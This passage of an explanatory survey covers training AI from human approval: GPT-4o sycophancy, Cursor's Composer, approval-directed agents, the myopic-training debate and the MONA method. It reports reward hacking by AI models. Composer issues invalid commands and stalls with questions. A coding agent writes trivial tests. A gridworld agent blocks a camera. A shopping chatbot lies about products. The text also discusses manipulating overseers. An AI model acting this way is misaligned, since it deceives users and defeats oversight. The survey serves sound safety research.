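In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than an agent whose simulated user varied more. The paper attributes this to over-optimization and warns that such high rewards often hide a loss of robustness. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users often agree with a model's mistakes, which the model can exploit. Some of what Williams and colleagues observed may therefore reflect the quirks of their simulated users.

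### What happened with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Users' approval can also hide the problem. People in a small trial had liked the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

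Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured the trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained an approval model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart from the user, which about 0.1% of messages did. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
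|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart as they finished a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the largest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly and for no reason. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training scored each response separately, but the approval model treated a sign that the conversation was ending as a sign of quality. In effect, the chatbot moved conversations toward the moment when people tend to approve.

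*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing a commercial chatbot, reports the same bias toward endings. It also reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then approve the answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favors long answers over questions. Bootstrapping could reduce this second bias by passing some of the answer's approval back to the question, but it would also pass back approval for flattery at the end. The developers decided the thumbs-up predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate responses.

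### Training coding models on what programmers accept

A programmer who accepts or rejects a suggested edit gives much the same yes or no as the overseer in the office. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on these decisions. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

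0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The designer has chosen how much the model gains from avoiding judgment. With +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, the threshold would be 50%. With 0 and −1, the model could never gain by suggesting anything.

Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of showing more suggestions elsewhere in the code. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of programming, that is about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

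The designer also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for an open-source editor plugin. That system counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does not accept it within 10 seconds. PVP instead treats a lack of response as approval.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

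Composer also learned two ways to avoid judgment. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking and start editing, so its rate of editing fell sharply. The developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

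Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to get work done notice when a model fails them. This is plausible for code, which a programmer can run, but less so for conversation, since users liked the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

At the time of the report, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The developers expect future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Training on this feedback will require assigning credit for one late verdict to many earlier actions, including any that changed what the user sees or expects by then.

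## Approval-directed agents and the dispute over myopic training

A late verdict that gives credit to many earlier actions also rewards whatever those actions did to the person giving it. An agent that ignores later verdicts gains nothing this way, but then someone else has to look ahead. In Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014), the overseer does. The agent chooses each action in two steps:

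1. It estimates the rating the overseer would give each available action after considering it at length.
2. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose the office assistant is deciding whether to open the payroll archive. After long consideration, the overseer weighs the benefit of an accurate report against the breach of confidentiality and gives the action a single rating. The assistant compares this with the rating for using last month's summary and takes the higher-rated action. It does not add any value propagated back from the approvals that the draft and the submission would earn later, so the overseer does the long-term planning when rating each action.

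The overseer rarely has to rate an action, because the agent acts on a prediction of the rating. The agent can predict what the overseer would say after hours of thought, or with assistants, powerful computers or hindsight, and one overseer can guide many agents. However, the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the agent's decisions. As Christiano notes, a chess program of this kind plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, whereas a program that propagates wins and losses back to earlier moves can discover better ones.

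### What the overseer has to know

The overseer has to choose ratings carefully even when the agent never adds them up. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent crosses.

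Christiano suggests two remedies and would probably use both. The overseer can judge the agent by what it knew, and so give a low rating for crossing a bridge it had not checked. The ratings can also reflect the stakes, which requires a finer scale than yes or no. If a safe crossing is rated 1, waiting 0.999 and a collapse 0, the agent waits, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

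An overseer can guide an agent without foreseeing everything. In Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, using at least as much evidence and thinking time as the agent has. Giving an agent a goal for the distant future is far harder, because someone has to decide which whole futures are good.

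### Stronger overseers from weaker agents

A capable agent may soon know more than a person can. Christiano proposes bootstrapping the overseer by using each agent to help oversee a slightly stronger one. *Approval-directed bootstrapping* points out that this needs little extra design. While rating an action, the overseer can consult another copy of the agent, and can get the same kind of help when rating that copy's actions. The agent is a poor assistant at first, but as it learns from the ratings, it helps the person give better ones.

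*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a training procedure with two learning programs, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system simply carries it out.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges it, the overseer examines the proposal with the help of further agents of the same kind. B gets a chance to challenge everything these helpers propose.
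4. The overseer gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge. The system drops the proposal and asks A for another.

As in decoupled approval, the system does not carry out the action that the overseer judges, so the action's effects in the world cannot change the verdict, but its description still can. Christiano therefore hopes that agents can explain their proposals nearly as well as they can choose them, that a person with helpers can judge as well as the helpers could, and that no proposal can corrupt the evaluation. The first hope is already hard to meet for a program that flies a drone, because the program may have no explanation for a particular motor command.

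An earlier version of the procedure passed each output through a slightly weaker program before the overseer saw it. Christiano dropped this filter after realizing that the stronger programs might find ways to communicate with it.

### Why errors might be milder

An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent works carelessly, and someone soon notices. If the agent is smarter than the overseer expected, it cannot use all of its intelligence. If the overseer wants the agent to shut down, shutting down is the highest-rated action.

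*Act based agents* extends the argument to other agents that follow a user's short-term preferences, such as agents that do what the user would do. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of it killing its user. Christiano compares good-enough behaviors, such as asking the user what to do, to a large "crater" with the right behavior at its center. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater should eventually reach the center, because it keeps asking and does not manipulate the answers.

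In the same essay, Christiano admits that approval-directed agents have only as much foresight as the user, and suggests that this is partly why they are robust. But he thinks it would be fine for the user to spend a few days evaluating a decision that took the agent a few seconds.

These arguments assume that the agent only predicts approval and does not scheme to get it. But an agent might develop goals of its own while working out what the overseer would say. Christiano called this probably the most important open question, and suggested applying approval to the agent's internal steps as well. An agent that performs each calculation because the overseer would approve of it has no reason to search for mistakes in the overseer's ratings, since the overseer would not approve of the search.

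### Today's overseer or tomorrow's

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) describes approval-directed agents as one of a series of attempts to prevent *wireheading*, earning a high score by interfering with whatever produces it.

| What the agent maximizes | How it could cheat |
|---|---|
| The reward it expects to receive | Alter the program that delivers the reward |
| The score that its present utility function gives a plan, when that score depends on how much a person will like the result | Manipulate the person |
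| The person's approval of the action itself | Find an action that the person wrongly approves of |

The second design solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, because the agent's current utility function gives plans to rewrite it a low score. The hard problem remains, since the function still refers to a person whom the agent can influence. Approval-directed agents address the hard problem by making the person's judgment part of the process that chooses the action.

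Suppose the assistant is considering whether to convince the overseer that old figures are good enough. If it maximizes future approval, the plan looks good, because a persuaded overseer will approve report after report. If it asks what today's overseer would think of the plan, the plan looks bad, because today's overseer believes old figures mislead clients. The assistant can look equally far ahead in both cases, but the first calculation uses the overseer's opinion after the persuasion and the second uses the opinion before it.

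A present evaluator is therefore a different protection from a discount factor (γ) of 0. Setting γ to 0 makes the assistant ignore later verdicts, whereas a present evaluator lets it consider consequences years away, provided that today's overseer judges how good they are.

### Byrnes's analogy with pride

Christiano's wider research program, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), was supposed to show how to build approval-directed agents. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, does not expect IDA to work well. He still defends the idea of approval-directed agents in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), arguing that people sometimes work this way.

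In Byrnes's example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but does not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick might impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh that Alex imagines is appalled by it now, so the plan feels bad and Alex drops it. Byrnes thinks this kind of pride comes from an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward.

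The analogy is evidence that an intelligent mind can judge its plans this way. It says less about how reliable the arrangement is, and Byrnes concedes that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if other motives were stronger. He also leaves open two problems that Demski had raised:

- *The learned stand-in.* Even one person considers several plans per second, and useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human can supply them, so the agent needs a learned imitation of the overseer. Byrnes asks what happens when the imitation and the real overseer come apart.
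- *Limited competence.* An agent designing advanced nanotechnology may consider plans in terms that the overseer has never heard of. An imitation of the overseer will not understand them either. An agent that seeks approval from the overseer in the outside world has less of this difficulty, because it can judge the plans with its own knowledge.

Byrnes had become more doubtful by July, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Hugh's approved examples all involve Hugh expressing approval, but they might not all involve honesty, so an AI that learns from them may learn to seem honest rather than be honest. Byrnes expects that an AI seeking immediate approval would flatter people, and that one seeking eventual approval would brainwash them.

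Byrnes also describes a dilemma about updating the stand-in. If it keeps learning from new verdicts, the agent will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the verdicts no longer match what the overseer intended. If it stops learning, what it has already learned will lose its meaning as the agent's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes now has more hope for an AI that hates being confused, since that hatred might grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

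### Any approval score is the long-term value of some reward

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 against relying on myopic training. His first objection was that it makes supervision harder. A system can learn to play Go from a simple rule about who won. Training it on approvals would require an overseer who understood the merit of every move, and Ngo estimated that this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, a myopic trainer has to judge an email when the agent sends it. If later rewards propagate back to earlier actions, the trainer can give the email 0, wait for the reply and then reward or penalize the agent.

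His second objection was mathematical. Let M(s,a) be any approval score, and suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest score. Ngo showed that some reward function makes the same behavior optimal for a far-sighted agent. Putting M in place of Q∗ in the Bellman equation for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = M(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ M(s′,a′)

With this reward, M satisfies the Bellman equation. It remains to show that nothing else does:

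1. Suppose two bounded functions both satisfy the equation, and the largest gap between them is D.
2. The rewards are the same for both, so the functions can differ only in the discounted value of the next state. That difference is at most γD.
3. Therefore D is at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0.

M is therefore the optimal Q-function for this reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a formal version of the proof. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a related result for language models by working backwards from the end of the text.

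Suppose M is 1 for an approved action and 0 for a rejected one, and γ = 0.9. The converted reward depends on what follows the action.

| What follows the action | Reward if approved | Reward if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A state with an approved action | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| A state where the overseer rejects everything | 1 | 0 |
| The end of the task | 1 | 0 |

If every later action is approved, an approved action has a long-term value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and a rejected action has a long-term value of −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. These values are exactly the overseer's scores. Subtracting 0.1 from both rewards gives 0 for approval and −1 for rejection, the scoring under which propagation cannot change the agent's choice.

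The conversion also removes the draft loop. With rewards of 1 and 0, reopening a finished draft forever is worth 6.31, while submitting it is worth 1. With the converted rewards, submitting is still worth 1, but reopening the draft forever is worth −2.69.

The second row of the table shows the drawback of converting the scores. An assistant that accepts an impossible noon deadline enters a state where the overseer rejects everything. The conversion gives it a reward of 1 for accepting, instead of 0.1, which makes up for the later rejections, so the assistant accepts the deadline at every γ, just as it would at γ = 0. The conversion reproduces the overseer's judgments, including the mistaken ones, and adds no foresight.

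### How much the equivalence proves

The equivalence shows that a discount factor of 0 does not by itself make an agent's behavior safe. If the overseer's scores favor a dangerous plan, an agent that looks one step ahead will follow it as readily as an agent trained on the converted rewards. But the result covers every possible M, including one that assigns random scores. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent that follows random scores also maximizes some long-term reward, and that this is no reason to think it is likely to seek power. Whether approval training is dangerous depends on the scores people would actually give.

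The equivalence also requires rewards that depend on both the state and the action. A designer who can reward only states cannot always make the conversion, for the same reason that they cannot represent an advantage.

Ngo acknowledged that the argument applies only if the agent cannot influence the training setup. Whether the agent gains from such influence depends on whether it changes the overseer's scores or the rewards computed from them. Suppose an action raises all the overseer's later scores by x. If the designer converts the scores the overseer actually gives into rewards, the higher later scores are worth γx to the agent, but the conversion also subtracts γx from the reward for that action, so the agent gains nothing. If the agent can instead raise the later rewards after the conversion, it gains as much as it would from raising ordinary verdicts. A myopic agent would ignore this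 gain.

Ngo did not think this difference mattered much in practice. He argued that, with basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to alter its training code by accident, so one that does alter it probably intended to, and the task is to prevent that intention from arising. This argument is less convincing for influence over people, which an agent can discover gradually, and Ngo found the case for myopia somewhat more persuasive there.

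Ngo still doubted that myopic training would prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer scores each paragraph. To judge whether the first paragraph starts a good novel, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the agent plans to include pro-AI propaganda, an accurate prediction will contain that propaganda, which may persuade the overseer to give the first paragraph a higher score. A vague prediction would be safer, but an overseer who cannot predict details also cannot judge whether an agent is making the right bolts for a rocket it will finish months later. Ngo concluded that predictions good enough to train a capable agent would also expose the overseer to manipulation.

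The argument is weaker if the overseer can withhold approval from anything that only a hidden plan would justify. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this in their one-step method, where a strategy the overseer does not understand earns no extra approval.

### Rohin Shah's reply

Rohin Shah (not the Shah of the E-COACH study) accepted the equivalence and agreed that supplying foresight is a burden for the overseer. He defended myopic training by arguing that people's mistakes are less dangerous when they give approvals than when they give rewards. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small error in an approval score probably will not. He gave the example of a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this earned points. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

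Adding up rewards can magnify a small error, as a longer version of the draft loop shows. Suppose the assistant reopens a finished draft, which the overseer rejects, and then takes 19 approved steps to finish it again. A designer trains the assistant on converted rewards with γ = 0.99, but the learned rewards are 0.06 too high at every step of the loop. Looping forever is worth about 1.5 and submitting is worth 1, so the assistant loops. If the assistant instead used approval scores at γ = 0, and those scores were 0.06 too high in the loop, reopening would score 0.06 and submitting 1, so it would submit.

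This is consistent with the equivalence, because if the designer converts the faulty scores exactly, the far-sighted agent also values reopening at 0.06. The harm comes from errors that enter after the conversion, or from asking people for rewards directly. Ho and colleagues' participants gave feedback that produced positive loops, even though most of their judgments of single steps were sensible.

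Rohin Shah also asked why anyone would convert approval scores to rewards. The scores already assign credit to each action, so an agent can learn them by ordinary prediction from fixed examples. The conversion undoes that credit assignment, and the agent then has to redo it with Q-learning, whose targets shift as the agent's estimates change.

Ngo replied that approvals look safe only when they leave out what makes an agent useful. Suppose an overseer approves actions that should lead to more berries. If gaining power leads to more berries, the overseer will give higher scores to actions that gain power. Rohin Shah answered that a person who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo responded that a person who could recognize the attempt could also penalize it when assigning rewards.

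Rohin Shah and Ngo also disagreed about whether the overseer should wait for results before scoring actions. Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole run before scoring each action, which would reduce the need for prediction. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and warned that it brings back the original problem. If a series of actions manipulates the overseer into admiring the final result, the overseer will give all of those actions higher scores, assigning credit much as a propagating agent would. Shah agreed that the run should end before the manipulation the designer fears has time to work.

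By the end, Rohin Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they can, because people often follow habits and rules, such as refusing to kill one person and use the organs to save five. He also assumed that the overseer would be more capable than the agent, with help from other AI systems. Ngo thought that training an agent to find new strategies would require attention to outcomes. Experiments with virtual dogs and small mazes cannot settle this, because the people in them already knew how to do the task.

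### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Neither side claimed that myopic training produces an agent that thinks only about the present. If the overseer's scores are accurate long-term values, an agent trained at γ = 0 has to estimate those values, and planning ahead is a good way to estimate them. Conversely, an agent with far-sighted Q-values does no planning when it acts, because it just picks the action with the highest Q-value.

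Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, focuses mainly on how the agent thinks. He calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how close it comes to what a particular group of people would say, and non-myopic if it chooses its output for its consequences. For example, a non-myopic model that learns to predict the people who consult it might give them simpler, less useful answers to make them easier to predict. Hubinger hopes that overseers can check for myopic thinking during training and so rule out deception without detecting it directly.

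He is wary of approval as a training signal. In *imitative amplification*, a person answers a question with an AI model's help, and training moves the model's own answer closer to the person's. Nobody rates the model's answer, so training doesn't reward it for being persuasive. In *approval-based amplification*, the person rates the model's answer, and a one-step method such as a version of TAMER or COACH trains the model to get high ratings. This could produce better answers, since people can often recognize a good idea they would not have had. But it also directly rewards the model for fooling the person, who relies on help from models trained the same way.

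In the exchange with Ngo, Hubinger argued that imitation avoids the novel-writing problem because the overseer never has to predict the consequences of the agent's answer. Ngo accepted this in theory but doubted that imitation could compete with other training methods. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that non-myopic training could produce an agent that thinks myopically.

Demski questioned whether training should be classified by its discount factor at all, because an agent trained at γ = 0 to imitate a Q-learning agent ends up behaving much like it. He suggested that a useful definition of myopic training should guarantee the property Rohin Shah wanted, that small errors in the scores are unlikely to cause large errors in behavior. Independent mistakes in a trusted overseer's answers would be tolerable, but a mistaken belief about what people value would not be if one helper passed it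 to the next and it affected many later judgments. Demski did not know how to make this definition precise.

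## One-step optimization with far-sighted approval

Rohin Shah later helped turn the view he had defended against Ngo into a training method. He is the senior author of the paper on MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is myopic, but each action's score includes the overseer's forecast of where the action will lead, so the score is a foresight approval. Christiano's approval-directed agents had a similar aim, which Farquhar and colleagues turned into a training objective and tested.

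### Replacing the value of the next state

One-step training drops the value of the next state, V(s′), from the agent's objective. MONA puts the overseer's judgment in its place. The agent picks the action that maximizes

rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for what the action achieves, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For a preparatory step such as collecting figures, rᴵ is often 0 and rᴬ supplies the whole score. Both V and rᴬ look ahead. However, V comes from rewards the agent went on to collect, while rᴬ comes from a forecast the overseer makes without checking what happened.

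Suppose the office assistant has found one weak figure. It can show the figure in the draft, or move it to an appendix that the overseer rarely reads. The overseer suspects no trick but finds the appendix slightly odd. With graded approvals, the scores might be:

| First action | Foresight approval | Later score for the draft | Total at γ = 0.9 | One-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
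| Move it to the appendix | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The ordinary assistant hides the figure, because the cleaner draft more than makes up for the lower approval. The MONA assistant shows it, although the overseer gives the same scores in both cases and never detects the trick. Hiding the figure is an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy whose high return requires at least two steps that would not have been enough individually.

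### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a score it is maximizing. In their diagram, the action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ, which affects both the next state, sᵢ₊₁, and the scores for step i.

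1. An ordinary agent maximizes the rewards of all later steps. For every later step j, a path runs aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and every later reward.
2. A MONA agent maximizes only rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ when it chooses aᵢ. The only paths to these scores are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ.
3. No path to either score passes through a later state or reward, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

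The theorem describes what training rewards, and an agent can have other reasons for its behavior. It might acquire a long-term goal as a side effect of training, then choose an action that commits it to pursuing that goal later. A harmful plan might also happen to look best to the overseer at every step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and offer no guarantee against them.

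The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval of its current action. If arguing that clients prefer short drafts raised the approval for using the appendix from 0.4 to 0.7, a MONA assistant would hide the figure too. Letting an agent explain its actions helps the overseer understand them but also makes this kind of persuasion more likely. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply.

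In a post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step gaming is an easier problem than multi-step gaming. One action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead an overseer than a long series does, and less chance to reach situations nobody has seen before. The designer can also keep each step small enough to limit the damage. The argument is plausible for tampering with a sensor, which takes preparation, but weaker for persuasion, which may take only one message.

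### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing a program to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured the programs' actual quality with separate, high-quality tests.

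Both methods used the same scores, and the researchers ran each ten times. Ordinary training produced a higher observed score than MONA, but its programs did badly on the separate tests, and MONA's true score was much better. The ordinary agent also received a score at every step, so step-by-step feedback alone did not prevent the gaming. The difference must come from passing the program's score back to the test-writing step.

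After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes. When asked for a program to sort a list, the MONA agent wrote one that did. At about 500 steps, the ordinary agent responded to this problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. The ordinary agent's gaming later settled into repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same answer.

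In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the paper's main authors, Filan challenged this experiment by asking what stops a MONA agent from writing easy tests. Easy tests are still correct, so a grader that checks only correctness should score them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner replied that one-step training doesn't push the agent toward easy tests, and that the model probably would not start out writing them. Lindner also thought the grader slightly preferred thorough tests, despite its instructions. The researchers never tried a grader that checked only correctness.

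The result may therefore depend on that slight preference, as the office example does on the gap between 0.6 and 0.4. Lindner considers such a preference realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd without knowing what the agent intended. If the overseer has no preference, MONA removes the pressure to cheat, but the outcome then depends on what the model already tends to do.

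The agent sometimes gamed the second step in isolation, by writing a program that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't discourage this, but the length penalty did, because such programs were long.

In another experiment with the same model, ordinary training led it to rely on an attribute that the designers had barred from loan decisions, but MONA did not.

### How far ahead is too far

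The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four gridworld in which the researchers could vary the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. Even if this took all 50 steps, the agent would earn 1.5, while the intended behavior earns less than 1.

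Farquhar and colleagues calculated foresight approval from the value of each state under a policy that pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera gains no approval, because this policy would not then use the second box. They then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer, and varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps.

| Foresight approval | Short horizon | Middle horizon | Long horizon |
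|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Pushes in one box | Starts to block the camera from some starting positions | Blocks the camera |
| Noisy | Often fails the task | Pushes in one box | Blocks the camera |

Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps worked with noisy approval. More noise raises the lower end of this range, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. Noise hardly changes the upper end, which depends on how many steps it takes for blocking the camera to benefit the agent. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, the agent could safely look further ahead. A designer would not know how many steps an unknown trick takes, and would have to choose a cautious horizon.

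Removing the approval made the agent less capable, but the agent blocked the camera less than one with very noisy approval. This fits the intended design, in which the short horizon keeps the agent safe and the approval makes it competent.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether one-step training succeeds only because it leads the agent to try better actions early on, so that it never discovers the trick of blocking the camera. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behavior from scratch. Because the agent was already using the trick, steering it toward other discoveries cannot explain the change, so the training must have changed its incentives as well.

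Random noise is a mild test of an overseer, as Lindner acknowledged, because it is unlikely to favor a subtle trick consistently. A person with a fixed bias might approve of the same preparatory step every time. The gridworld results do not show how large such a bias could be before MONA failed.

A longer horizon does not always make an agent better at its task. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent chooses between two three-step paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100.

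| Horizon | First path, as the agent counts it | Second path, as the agent counts it | Total it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | 91 |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | −91 |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | 91 |

The one-step agent does well by luck. An agent with a short horizon could, by the same kind of luck, start a trick longer than its horizon because the first step happened to score well, then find the rest within that horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks, but because it can happen, they cannot prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of them.

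### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who waits to see how things turn out, instead of forecasting, undoes MONA's protection. If approval of step i depends on a later state, the causal diagram gains an arrow from that state to rᵢᴬ. The agent's action can then affect a score it is maximizing through the later state, so the agent again has an incentive to shape what happens later. In the office example, an overseer who scored the first step after reading the draft would give more credit for hiding the weak figure than for showing it.

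Having a separate model finish the task does not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as approval for the agent's summary of the application. As in decoupled approval, the agent's own later behavior could not affect the score. The agent still learned to slant the tone of its summary so that the frozen model relied on the barred attribute without detecting that it was doing so.

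Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on a score | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may be wrong or open to persuasion |
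| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score from a trick without revealing the trick |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

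They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. A very accurate simulator can be worse than the overseer's own rough forecast, because it may predict that the client will love the report without showing that this is because the report leaves out a bad figure.

Filan pointed out that the danger arises when an overseer can tell that an action will lead to a high score but not how. An overseer who cannot see that a trick will raise the score gives it no extra approval, and one who understands the trick rejects it. But suppose an agent proposes setting up a company or writing a program to pursue some target. The overseer can predict that the target will be met, but not what the company or program will do to meet it. Lindner agreed that approving such a plan makes the score depend on the outcome again, and had no general rule for avoiding this.

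### The case for judging with hindsight

A forecast can be a weak point because the agent may influence it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy. A customer who rates the advice right after the conversation has to predict how well the purchase will turn out, based on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the products sound better than they are.

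Their remedy is to simulate what happens next before asking for a rating. A language model plays the customer, who chooses one of three products or none. The simulated customer judges the advice only after the simulation reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs. The designers can withhold the conversation from the simulator so that a false promise cannot change the simulated result.

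Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer really did by scoring buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have done scores 0.8. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true score fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose and the true score became positive. When a customer asked for an 8K television and none was available, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two models had 8K screens, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. In a study with human participants, hindsight training also improved participants' results and satisfaction.

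These findings concern a different problem from the one that MONA's rule against using outcomes addresses, so they don't contradict it. In the model that Liang and colleagues analyze, the chatbot finishes talking and the customer then acts alone. The chatbot has no later steps in which to set up a trick, and it cannot change a television's resolution, so the lie shows up in the outcome. In the office example, the draft is an outcome that the assistant has already doctored, so waiting for it makes the overseer easier to fool. Keeping the conversation out of a simulator would not help either, because the simulator would still start from a world in which the figure was in the appendix.

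Farquhar and colleagues treat the shopping problem as single-step gaming. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep foresight approval and give the overseer better help in judging each action. The drawback for now is that a hurried person rating a sales pitch has no such help. Judging in hindsight seems better when the agent can't alter the outcome or hide what matters about it.

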